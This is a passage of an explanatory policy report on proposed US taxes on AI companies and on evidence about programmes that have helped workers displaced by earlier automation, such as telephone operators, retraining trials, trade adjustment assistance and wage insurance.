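| Charge for harm | A charge on each unit of harm, such as a tonne of carbon dioxide | Warren's excise on data centres' energy | Many harms have no measurable unit |
| Slow automation | A small, temporary tax on machines, or an end to tax breaks for them | Casar's excise on tokens | It may also stop useful automation |
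| Share unusual profits | A tax on profits above a normal return, or public shareholdings | Sanders's levy on company shares | The profits may never arrive |
| Replace lost income tax | Broad taxes on consumption or on income from capital | Casar's excise, in small part | Consumption taxes weigh most on poorer households |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives examples of costs that AI companies shift onto others: environmental pressure on nearby communities, lost work for employees and artists, and risks from the rapid development of frontier models. A tax can handle pollution because officials can measure it, but a tax is much less useful against dangerous models. If a government taxed computing power at 10%, a developer would owe $100 million on a $1 billion training run whether or not it tested the model properly. The tax might make training runs smaller or rarer,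 but liability or a licence would give the developer a better reason to make the model safe.

Unusual profits are hard to identify in advance. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth is worth $15 billion. The investors have made $5 billion overall, but the tenth company seems to have made $14 billion. If a government took half of that $14 billion, the investors would lose $2 billion overall and might not invest again. A tax on unusual profits therefore needs to give investors credit for their failures.

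### Sanders's levy on shares

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with annual receipts above $200 million from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each company would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the fund. It would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders' stakes would be halved.

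Taking shares has an advantage over taxing profits. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, but their shares are already worth a lot.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose company directors, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. The president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause, a protection that may not survive the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, argues that government directors would slow innovation.

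Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax, but the fund would also receive shares whenever a company issued more. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $2 billion, and the company raises $100 million by selling new shares. The company must also give the fund enough free shares to keep the fund's stake at half. The company is now worth $2.1 billion, so the fund has gained $50 million and the older private shareholders have lost $50 million. The same rule covers shares that companies give to their staff. AI developers would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, and the debt would make them more fragile in a downturn.

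*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund's worth "at current valuations" and promises everyone more than $1,000 from a yearly payout of 5%. The sum is right for a population of about 342 million:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million = $1,023

The payment estimate assumes that the companies would keep their value after the law passed. Issuing new shares does not by itself change what a whole company is worth, but investors would probably pay less for one whose directors may put other goals above profit. If share prices fell by half, the payment would fall to about $510. Sanders's office answers that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households would still get smaller cheques.

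Much of the $7 trillion has no market price. Half of OpenAI would be worth about $0.7 trillion at the valuation it has been seeking, so a large part of the total must come from chipmakers such as Nvidia and from AI businesses inside companies such as Microsoft. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate them.

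The fund would also need cash. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from company dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms are unprofitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For the fund to receive $350 billion from its half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If dividends came to 1% of the shares' value instead of 5%, each person would get about $205.

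### Alaska's oil dividend

Sanders's bill cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a precedent. Alaskans voted in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and since 1982 the fund has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

In a 2018 study, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether Alaska's yearly dividend made people work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. The share of Alaskans with a job did not fall, though the share in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any wish to work less. Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn used differences in family size and in the yearly dividend, and found that people worked somewhat fewer hours. A payment of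 $1,000 from an AI fund would probably have a similarly small effect, but the effect of a payment large enough to live on is hard to predict from the Alaskan results.

Alaska invests its oil money in thousands of shares, bonds and properties around the world, so a fall in the oil price does not stop the dividend. Sanders's fund would hold only shares in AI companies. It would also base each payout on a single year's prices, whereas Alaska now uses a five-year average. Nvidia's shares lost about two-thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022, and a similar fall across the industry would cut the public's payments just as AI companies were laying off staff.

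The dividend has also been vulnerable to politics. In 2016, when oil income collapsed, Alaska's governor cut the payment by more than half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend in each budget, and the dividend has competed with schools and other services for money since. Congress would likewise have to approve each payout from the AI fund. The government would also own half of the companies it regulates, and voters who received AI dividends might resist safety rules that reduced them.

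### Casar's tax on tokens

Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives on 6 August, would tax large AI companies to fund public jobs. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more, when unemployment is 5% or less. Both rates would rise with unemployment. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, unemployment would be measured by U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work.

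Suppose an insurer buys $10 million of tokens a year, at the market price, to process claims. The developer works out both amounts:

Token value: 2% × $10 million = $200,000

Revenue: 3% × $10 million = $300,000

The developer owes $300,000. On ordinary sales the revenue figure will always be higher, so the "token tax" would mostly work as a 3% tax on AI sales. The token figure matters when a developer hides the price. If the developer sold the same tokens for $4 million as part of a software package, the tax on revenue would be only $120,000, so it would owe the $200,000 token figure instead. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that his proposal would tax the higher amount because companies might otherwise redefine a token.

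The developer pays the tax to the Treasury, but others may bear the cost. If the insurer has no good alternative, the developer can recover the tax by raising its price about 3%, and the insurer may then charge its policyholders more. If the insurer can easily switch to an untaxed competitor, the developer has to bear the tax itself.

The insurer could also run an open-weight model itself. If this cost $10.2 million a year, it would be more expensive than the untaxed service but cheaper than the taxed one, at $10.3 million. According to Casar's release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company deploying an open-weight model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The insurer could reply that its staff had retired and the model was handling new claims. To disprove this, an inspector would need to know how many people the insurer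 would have employed without the model. The incentive to avoid the tax would also grow as unemployment rose, because the tax rate would rise too.

Public jobs are expensive compared with the revenue the tax would raise. At the lowest rate, 3%, every $100 billion of taxable sales would raise $3 billion. That would pay for 37,500 jobs if each cost $80,000 a year, including benefits and materials. A million jobs would cost $80 billion, which a 3% tax would raise only if taxable AI sales reached almost $2.7 trillion, so the rate would have to rise a great deal in a jobs crisis.

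The Tax Foundation opposes an AI excise and finds no evidence yet of massive disruption. Casar's trigger partly answers this objection by keeping the tax low while unemployment is low. But unemployment can rise for reasons other than AI, as when the pandemic pushed it to 14.8% in April 2020. A similar shock would raise the tax on AI companies that had caused none of the job losses. Choi and Connell, whose proposal appears on TaxProf Blog, would have an independent body estimate how much unemployment AI itself had caused, which would be a fairer trigger but much harder to measure.

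### Fuel, electricity and the problem of a moving target

The fuel tax is a useful precedent for a tax on tokens or data-centre electricity, because all three apply to something companies already meter. Oregon introduced the first fuel tax in February 1919, at one cent a gallon, and spent the money on roads. Every state had one by 1929. Motorists paid roughly in proportion to how much they drove and could see what they got in return. States could also collect the tax from a modest number of distributors instead of from every driver.

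The federal fuel tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has cut its buying power by more than half. Congress has had to add more than $250 billion from other sources to the highway fund since 2008. A fixed charge per token would instead grow heavier relative to price, because token prices tend to fall. A tax of ten cents per million tokens adds 1% to a price of $10, but 10% to a price of $1. According to The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman has also objected that Mandarin uses two to three times as many tokens as English, so a flat charge would tax the same message more heavily in Mandarin. Casar's percentages avoid both problems, though his revenue would fall with prices.

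Exemptions made the fuel tax harder to enforce. American truckers owed tax on diesel, but almost identical fuel was untaxed when sold for heating or farming. In 1993 the government began to require red dye in the untaxed fuel so that inspectors could detect it in a truck's tank. Justin Marion and Erich Muehlegger found that sales of taxed diesel then rose by about a quarter, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell. Many truckers had evidently been evading the tax. A tax on only the AI tokens that replace workers would be hard to enforce because there is no equivalent way to identify them.

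Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax the electricity used by data centres, which is easier to measure than a token's purpose. *Tax AI and Invest in People* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) presents the tax as a way to share AI's gains, alongside higher taxes on the wealthy and on corporations. She wants the charge to grow with the size of the data centre, according to the Miami Herald. If the tax rate rose with size, and not just the total charge, companies could save money by building several smaller sites instead of a large one, which would not reduce the total harm.

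Representative Andrea Salinas has made a similar proposal. Her bill would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with a capacity above one megawatt, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That revenue implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is what a government laboratory estimated American data centres used in 2023. They use considerably more now, so the tax would probably raise more than she projects.

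A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would hardly slow AI development. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay about $88 million, but it costs tens of billions to build and equip. The tax also matches climate damage poorly because the rate is the same for all electricity. A gas plant emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne does $190 of damage, so the right charge would be 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for gas power and almost nothing for wind.

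### Why economists usually leave machines untaxed

In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees set out the standard case against taxing inputs to production. A tax on machines pushes companies towards methods that use more labour and materials for the same output, so there is less for everyone to share. The government could instead raise the money by taxing what people earn or buy.

Suppose a shop can pay a cashier $40,000 a year or rent a checkout machine for $30,000. Without a tax, the shop would rent the machine, and the cashier could do something useful elsewhere. A 50% tax would raise the machine's price to $45,000, so the shop would keep the cashier. The government would collect nothing, and the shop would spend $10,000 a year more than it would without the tax.

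Now suppose the machine costs $42,000. Without taxes, the shop would keep the cashier, whose wage is $40,000. But employers pay 7.65% in payroll tax, which raises the cost of employing her to $43,060, so the shop rents the machine even though it costs more before tax. A 5% tax on the machine would raise its cost to $44,100 and save a job that would be lost only because of the payroll tax. Cutting the payroll tax would do the same.

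The second case supports the argument in Casar's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that replacing a worker brings a tax break. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at only about 5%. Much automation would go ahead even if the taxes were equal, because the machines would still be cheaper.

A modest machine tax may also make sense if displaced workers cannot easily move to other work. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government should tax robots while people who chose their careers before the robots arrived are still working, and stop once they have retired. Martijn Beraja and Nathan Zorzi reached a related result for workers who cannot borrow enough to live on while they retrain. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, using evidence on American industrial robots,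 estimated the best rate to be between 1% and 3.7%. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising. Their estimates are for factory robots, and AI may affect many more occupations at once.

Ending a tax break can have much the same effect as a small robot tax. American companies can deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year. For $100 million of chips, this saves $21 million in tax immediately instead of $4.2 million a year for five years. With interest at 8%, getting the saving sooner is worth about $3 million, or 3% of the price. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to end the break for data centres. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation objects to singling out data centres and warns that investment may move abroad. Applying slower deductions to all equipment would remove the first objection but would also tax useful investment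 unrelated to AI.

### If wages stop paying for government

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) estimates that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. A worker who earns $60,000 pays about $5,000 in income tax, and she and her employer pay $9,180 in payroll taxes. If her employer replaces her with $20,000 of tokens, Casar's tax at 3% brings in $600. The employer saves about $44,000, and if it pays the full 21% corporate rate on that, the Treasury recovers another $9,200. The government is still about $4,400 worse off until she finds another job.

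Many large companies pay much less than 21%. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. At Microsoft's rate, the Treasury would recover only about $1,100 of corporate tax from the employer and lose $12,500 in total. A stronger corporate tax would do far more to replace this lost revenue than a 3% charge on tokens. Warren's call for a corporate minimum tax, described in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), would therefore address the loss better than her energy excise.

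Britain faced a small version of this problem when railways began to replace stagecoaches, whose operators paid a mileage duty. Parliament extended the duty to railway passengers in 1832, and in 1842 it set the rate at 5% of the companies' passenger receipts. A tax on receipts, like a token tax, would apply even to a company that makes a loss. At a rate of 3%, it would take the entire profit of a company that spends $97 to earn $100.

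The railway duty also changed the service. Gladstone's Act of 1844 required penny-a-mile trains and exempted them from the duty, and companies and tax officials argued for decades over which trains qualified. In 1883 Parliament exempted all fares of up to a penny a mile and gave officials power to require cheap trains for workers. The rest of the duty lasted until 1929, by which time buses and cars were taking the railways' passengers. The duty raised revenue from railways as they replaced coaches, which had also been taxed, but the money went into the general budget and none was set aside for coachmen.

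Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption. They approve of a token tax on consumers but would exempt businesses, while Casar wants to charge big corporations more than individuals. Each position suits its purpose, since Casar considers slower adoption partly an advantage. A value-added tax, common outside the United States, raises revenue without taxing business inputs. At a rate of 10%, a law firm that buys $100 of tokens pays $10 in tax. If it sells $500 of advice, it collects $50 in tax from its client, deducts the $10 and sends the government $40. The client bears the whole tax, and the firm has no tax reason to avoid AI. Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend most of what they earn, so the government would have to return some of the money to them.

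Even taxes on consumption could eventually raise little revenue. *Public finance in the age of AI*, the working paper behind Korinek and Lockwood's article, considers a later stage in which AI systems do almost all the work and use much of what the economy produces. An autonomous company that reinvested everything in data centres would pay little in wages and earn little taxable profit, and people would consume little of its output. Governments might then have to tax its accumulation of resources directly, although the same tax today would mostly discourage useful investment.

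It is uncertain whether labour's share of income is already falling. Korinek and Lockwood say it has declined in recent decades, while the Cato Institute finds labour's share of net income close to the historical average. Net income leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which has grown as companies buy more computers and software. Tax revenue also depends on the size of the economy. If labour income is taxed at 25% and capital income at 12.5%, moving a tenth of national income from labour to capital costs the government 1.25% of national income. If the two taxes together had been raising 20% of national income, economic growth of about 7% would make up the loss.

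### The 1998 limits on internet taxes

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down and send it elsewhere. Whether AI would move abroad depends on what Congress taxes. A charge on electricity gives companies a reason to build data centres in other countries. A tax on sales to American customers applies wherever the model runs, so companies could not avoid it by moving, provided that the government can make foreign developers pay.

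In October 1998, Congress accepted a similar argument that taxes could slow a young industry. For three years, the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred new state and local taxes on internet access and taxes that treated online trade worse than ordinary trade. Some states that already taxed access could continue. In 2004, Donald Bruce, John Deskins and William Fox compared states and found no evidence that taxing access had reduced internet use.

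Online shops got more help from an older rule. In 1992 the Supreme Court confirmed that states could not make a seller collect sales tax unless it had a physical presence there. Austan Goolsbee estimated in 2000 that charging ordinary sales taxes online might cut the number of internet buyers by up to 24%. So the exemption probably sped up the growth of online shopping, partly at the expense of local shops that had to charge the tax. The Court abandoned the rule in 2018, when Amazon was already one of the most valuable companies in the world.

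Congress extended the three-year ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, when most Americans were online. The ban could still hinder state taxes on AI. If a state taxed advice from a chatbot but not the same advice from a person in an office, developers could argue that the tax discriminated against online trade.

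## What has helped workers displaced by new machines?

Several of the AI taxes proposed in Congress would fund help for displaced workers. The federal government has offered such help since the 1960s, and researchers have tested much of it. Unions have also bargained with employers for protection. Telephone operators are the best-documented case of workers displaced before any of this help existed.

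### The telephone operators

In 1920 a telephone caller usually spoke first to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2% of American working women did this job, most of them young. Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves, and between 1920 and 1940 it replaced most local operators in over half of the network. AT&T, which ran most of that network, converted it city by city, so researchers can compare cities that converted at different times, which is rarely possible with a national law.

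In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared 261 small cities that had changed to dial telephones by 1940 with almost 2,600 that had not. Each changeover took only minutes, and the number of young women working as operators in the city then fell by 50% to 80%.

Women often changed their names when they married, which made them hard to trace from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that genealogists had put online, and followed about 27,000 telephone operators for ten years. They compared these women with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that still connected calls by hand.

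Operators whose city had changed were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected. These averages understate the harm to women who wanted a career, because many operators would have left work within ten years anyway. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had jobs a year later, but many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

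The young women who would have become operators did better. Feigenbaum and Gross found almost no change in the share of young women with jobs after a city changed to dialling. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, and much of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. The lost operator jobs came to only 0.66 points, so some young women may have gone without work. Employment did fall in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

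AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, so the study mostly describes white women, who had more job options than Black women. Automatic telephone switching replaced only one occupation, while AI could affect many at once, including the kinds of office jobs that the next generation of would-be operators took instead.

### Retraining

In October 1955 a congressional subcommittee held nine days of hearings on automation. It mainly recommended keeping the economy growing so that displaced workers could find other jobs. The subcommittee also said that companies should bear the "human costs of displacement and retraining" when they automate, according to *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025). Congress instead made taxpayers cover much of the cost of retraining through the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962.

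The Act offered unemployed workers up to 52 weeks of training. Men mostly learned trades such as welding and car repair, and women learned clerical work. Mullin (2022), in *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*, explains that after unemployment fell below 4%, the programme shifted towards people who had never been ready for a steady job. The programme was therefore a poor test of whether retraining can help large numbers of displaced workers.

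In a 1978 study, the economist Orley Ashenfelter estimated that training raised men's earnings by between $150 and $500 a year at first, but by perhaps half as much after five years. Women gained between $300 and $600 a year, with no sign of a decline. He also found that trainees' earnings had dipped just before they enrolled. Some of that dip would have reversed without any training, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of training.

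The government later avoided that problem by paying for a randomised trial of its main training programmes. From late 2011, researchers assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three groups, according to Mathematica, the research firm that led the trial. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get help from staff, including one-to-one advice and skills assessments. The third could get all of this plus federal money for training.

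Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports no gain in earnings from the offer of training over the next 30 months. But 41% of the people who could get staff help without training money found training elsewhere, compared with 50% of those who could get both. The trial therefore measured the effect of nine more people in every hundred getting trained. Suppose training raises a person's pay by $4,000 a year. The average difference between the two groups would be only:

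9% × $4,000 = $360

A difference that small is easy to miss. Bryan Wilson (2019) of the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more training, argues that the trial reached no conclusion about vocational training and was never designed to. He is right that the trial does not show training is useless, but only 41% of people in the training group who studied for a particular occupation found work in it, a poor result for a programme meant to lead to specific jobs.

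Help from staff had clearer benefits. It raised earnings by $7,100, or 20%, over 30 months according to a survey, and by $3,300, or 7%, over three years according to government records. The lower figure is more believable because the records covered everyone in the trial and did not depend on memory. Even a $3,300 gain is surprisingly large, since people offered this help received an average of only 27 more minutes of individual advice than those offered basic services.

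Displaced workers may gain less from training than other unemployed people. Mullin cites a 2016 review by Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith, which found that federal training programmes raised earnings for adults in general but seemed "worse than useless" for dislocated workers. One likely reason is that experienced workers give up more pay by spending months in a classroom.

### Help for workers who lost jobs to imports

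Trade Adjustment Assistance, also created in 1962, gave income support and training to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. It is a close precedent for an AI programme because applicants had to prove what had caused their job loss. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications received in the first six years. After Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, about 1.3 million workers qualified in seven years. The Reagan administration was stricter, and approvals fell from 81% of applications in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. The programme lapsed in 2022.

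An official 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance found that participants were still earning less four years later than other unemployed workers with similar backgrounds. Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited this and three earlier evaluations as a reason to let the programme expire.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable result by using differences between the officials who handled the cases. Some investigators approved more applications than others, and which investigator a group of workers got was largely a matter of chance. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of workers and a strict one approves 60%. If the lenient investigator's workers go on to earn an average of $10,000 more, the gain for each additional worker approved is:

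$10,000 ÷ (80% − 60%) = $50,000

The approval rates are invented, but the $50,000 is close to Hyman's estimate of what approved workers gained over ten years. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

The studies' results differ partly because they used different comparison groups. A worker whose factory closed because of imports may live in a town where other factories are closing too, so he may do worse than an unemployed person elsewhere of the same age and past pay. People who find a new job quickly also have little reason to enrol. The official evaluation could not fully adjust for either problem, whereas Hyman compared workers who had all applied. The official evaluation also followed people for only four years, which included their time in training and, for many, the recession that began in late 2007.

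Hyman's comparison is more convincing, although it applies to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator mattered. It suggests that the programme helped many of the people it reached. Leibenluft stresses that it failed to reach many others, and a programme that required proof of an AI-related layoff could easily repeat that failure. Britain's Redundancy Payments Act of 1965 avoided the problem by entitling workers with enough service to a lump sum from their employer, whether they lost their jobs to machines, imports or a fall in orders.

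### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over could get it through Trade Adjustment Assistance. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* explains that it covered up to half of the gap for up to two years. The most anyone could receive was $10,000, according to Leibenluft. Suppose a machinist who earned $45,000 can find only a warehouse job at $35,000:

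50% × ($45,000 − $35,000) = $5,000 a year

The displaced worker would have $40,000 a year for two years, which may persuade him to take the warehouse job instead of waiting for a better one. Critics might worry that he would be stuck in a bad job once the payments stopped.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who could get it were more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned more in total over the longer run. Most of the gain in earnings came from spending less time out of work. *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same researchers' summary for the New York Fed, adds that the programme saved the government money because workers claimed fewer benefits and paid more tax.

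*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), an earlier study of workers in Virginia, suggested that training and wage insurance had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. But wage insurance reaches people sooner and doesn't require officials to guess which skills employers will want. The evidence comes from people around 50, and a 25-year-old might lose more by settling for a poor job early in a career.

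### What unions bargained for

Two American unions' agreements shared the gains from changes at work more directly. In 1936 most of the large railways and their unions signed the Washington Job Protection Agreement, which covered workers affected when railways combined their operations. A worker moved to a lower-paid job received the difference for up to five years. One who lost his job received 60% of his previous pay for between six months and five years, provided he had at least a year's service. A man with 15 years' service who earned $150 a month would therefore get:

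60% × $150 × 60 months = $5,400

In 1940 Congress made job protection a condition of railway mergers. This protection did not cover jobs lost to new equipment or falling traffic, so it did not help a boilermaker whose repair shop closed because diesel engines had replaced steam. Employment on the large American railways fell from about 1.35 million in 1947 to about 780,000 in 1960, mostly for those two reasons.

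In 1960 the dockers' union on the US West Coast agreed to let employers bring in machines and drop rules that required unnecessary workers. In return, employers paid $29 million over five and a half years for earlier retirement and guaranteed pay, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockers. Dockers soon moved much more cargo per hour, but trade grew so quickly that employers never had to pay out on the wage guarantee during the first agreement.

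Partially registered dockers and casual workers did the same work without the same guarantees. Even the fully registered men were not secure for long, because containers moved much of their work inland. In 1971 West Coast dockers began a strike that lasted more than four months in total, partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

Neither agreement has a good comparison group, so it is hard to measure how much it helped union members. Both depended on a union that could shut down an industry. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers now belong to a union. Unionized screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike in 2023.

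### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI may be affecting a different age group than the automation of telephone exchanges did. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in August 2025, using American payroll records, that employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work at the same companies. Employment among older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. Employers seemed to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff.

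Other evidence shows less disruption. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched a survey of Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours by 2024. In March 2026, Leibenluft described the research as inconclusive and at times contradictory. The American and Danish studies cover periods before the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what employers are doing now.

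The American figures do not show that fewer young people are working overall. The telephone study also found a collapse in hiring for one entry-level job, though most of the young women affected seem to have found other work. But if beginners are losing out on jobs, most of the help described above would not reach them, because a graduate who cannot find a first job has not been laid off and has no previous wage to insure.

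### The AI proposals

The worker proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in whom they would help and in whether they depend on other jobs being available.

| Proposal | Who benefits | Who may miss out | Does it depend on other jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI-related layoffs | Officials, who get better data | People whom employers never hire | No |
| Retraining | People who can find work in a new field | People who cannot afford time without pay | Yes |
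| Wage insurance | People who accept lower-paid work | People who are still unemployed | Yes |
| Public jobs | Unemployed people who can do the work | People unable to do the jobs on offer | No |
| Shorter hours | Staff whose employer still needs some labour | People already out of work, unless employers hire | Partly |
| Worker seats or a say over AI | Current employees | Contractors and job applicants | No, but the employer must still need staff |

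#### Reporting layoffs

According to Osmonbekov, one House bill would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a Senate bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, would improve how the government tracks such layoffs and forecasts automation. It would also commission a study of rapid retraining.

Better data would help Congress decide how much to spend, but employers' explanations for job cuts are unreliable. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it may hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. In March 2025 New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices, and in the first months no company cited automation as the cause. Layoff notices also miss companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave. Payroll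 records like those that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used would show that change without asking employers to explain it.

#### Retraining funds and wage insurance

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to give companies a tax credit for training workers in AI skills. Osmonbekov reports that the credit would cover 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year. A company would reach the limit after spending about $8,300 on one person. Some companies would claim the credit for training they had already planned, and workers they had laid off would get nothing. Senator Ron Wyden would tax data centres and spend some of the money on displaced workers.

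The trial results support starting with personal help from staff, which costs little and seems to work. Congress could also revive wage insurance and open it to younger workers, without asking whether AI caused the job loss. Leibenluft argues that speed matters most in delivering help, and officials can compare a worker's old and new payslips much faster than they can investigate why an employer cut staff.

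#### Public jobs

Representative Greg Casar's bill would use its AI tax to create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Congress funded public jobs on a large scale in the 1970s. Mullin says some observers suspected cities and states of using the federal money for staff they would have hired anyway. If a city had already planned to hire 100 street cleaners and used the money to pay them, it would create no extra jobs. Congress tightened the rules in 1978 and in 1982 replaced the programme with one that focused on training.

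#### Shorter hours

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Suppose a company has 100 employees who work 40 hours a week at $30 an hour, and AI cuts the labour it needs from 4,000 hours to 3,200. It could keep 80 people on full hours or all 100 on 32 hours:

80 × 40 × $30 = $96,000 a week

100 × 32 × $37.50 = $120,000 a week

The second choice protects every job but leaves the company's wage bill the same as before AI, so the company has less reason to adopt AI, or to keep all 100 people once the law allows it to cut staff. France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, and most workers kept their pay. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had worked 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs. Employers can more easily afford shorter hours if pay falls somewhat and the government makes up part of the lost pay.

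#### A say over AI at work

Representative Ro Khanna wants workers to have a say in how their employers use AI, as Schneier and Sanders note. Some proposals would also put workers on company boards. Germany has long required this at many companies, but a 1994 change in the law removed the requirement for some new ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Having workers on the board had no clear effect on wages, and companies that had them invested more in equipment, so worker board members did not seem to hold back new technology.

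These workers held a third of the seats, so shareholders could still outvote them. A right to negotiate before an employer introduces AI might do more to protect jobs, because staff could ask for notice, retraining or a promise to cut jobs only as people retire. AT&T's local companies usually needed two to three years to prepare an exchange for dialling, which left time for such planning, but an employer can start using an AI agent within days.

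### If there are too few other jobs

Training and job-search help can improve one person's chances without increasing the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 60 vacancies, a programme that trains 20 of them may help those 20 get jobs, but 40 people will still be unemployed. Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues found signs of this in France, where they varied by area the share of young job seekers who received intensive help. Some of the gains came at the expense of people who did not get the help, especially where jobs were scarce. The American trial did not measure this effect, so the benefits of the programme it tested may be smaller for society than for participants.

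Wage insurance has the same limit, because it pays only people who have found work. The 1955 subcommittee could reasonably rely on growth, since the economy created millions of jobs over the next decade. Growth might not be enough if AI could do most new jobs as cheaply as it does the old ones. Shorter hours could then spread the remaining work among more people, and public dividends could support people without jobs if the government could raise enough money.

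The government could also hire people directly. The Works Progress Administration, the largest American programme of this kind, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in late 1938, roughly a third of the unemployed. It built roads, schools and parks. President Roosevelt ordered its closure in December 1942 because the war had created enough other jobs. A programme for workers displaced by AI might have to run indefinitely, so it would need work the public would keep paying for, such as caring for children and the elderly.

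## Who should make the rules: towns, states, nations or international bodies?

Most AI policies could come from several levels of government. A town can refuse a data centre, a state can make developers report accidents, and Congress can override both. But only a national government could pay for public jobs on the scale of the Works Progress Administration.

### Local consent and national markets

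Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, describe a common principle in economics. The most local government that can manage a problem should handle it, provided that it also bears the full effects of its decision. Suppose a data centre would bring a town $20 million a year in taxes and wages, and cost it $5 million in noise and lost water. It would also add $30 million a year to electricity bills in the rest of the state. The town gains $15 million by approving it, but the state as a whole loses:

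$20m − $5m − $30m = −$15m

The state should decide who pays for a data centre's power. The town can still decide about the noise, because only its residents hear it and they can vote out councillors who ignore them.

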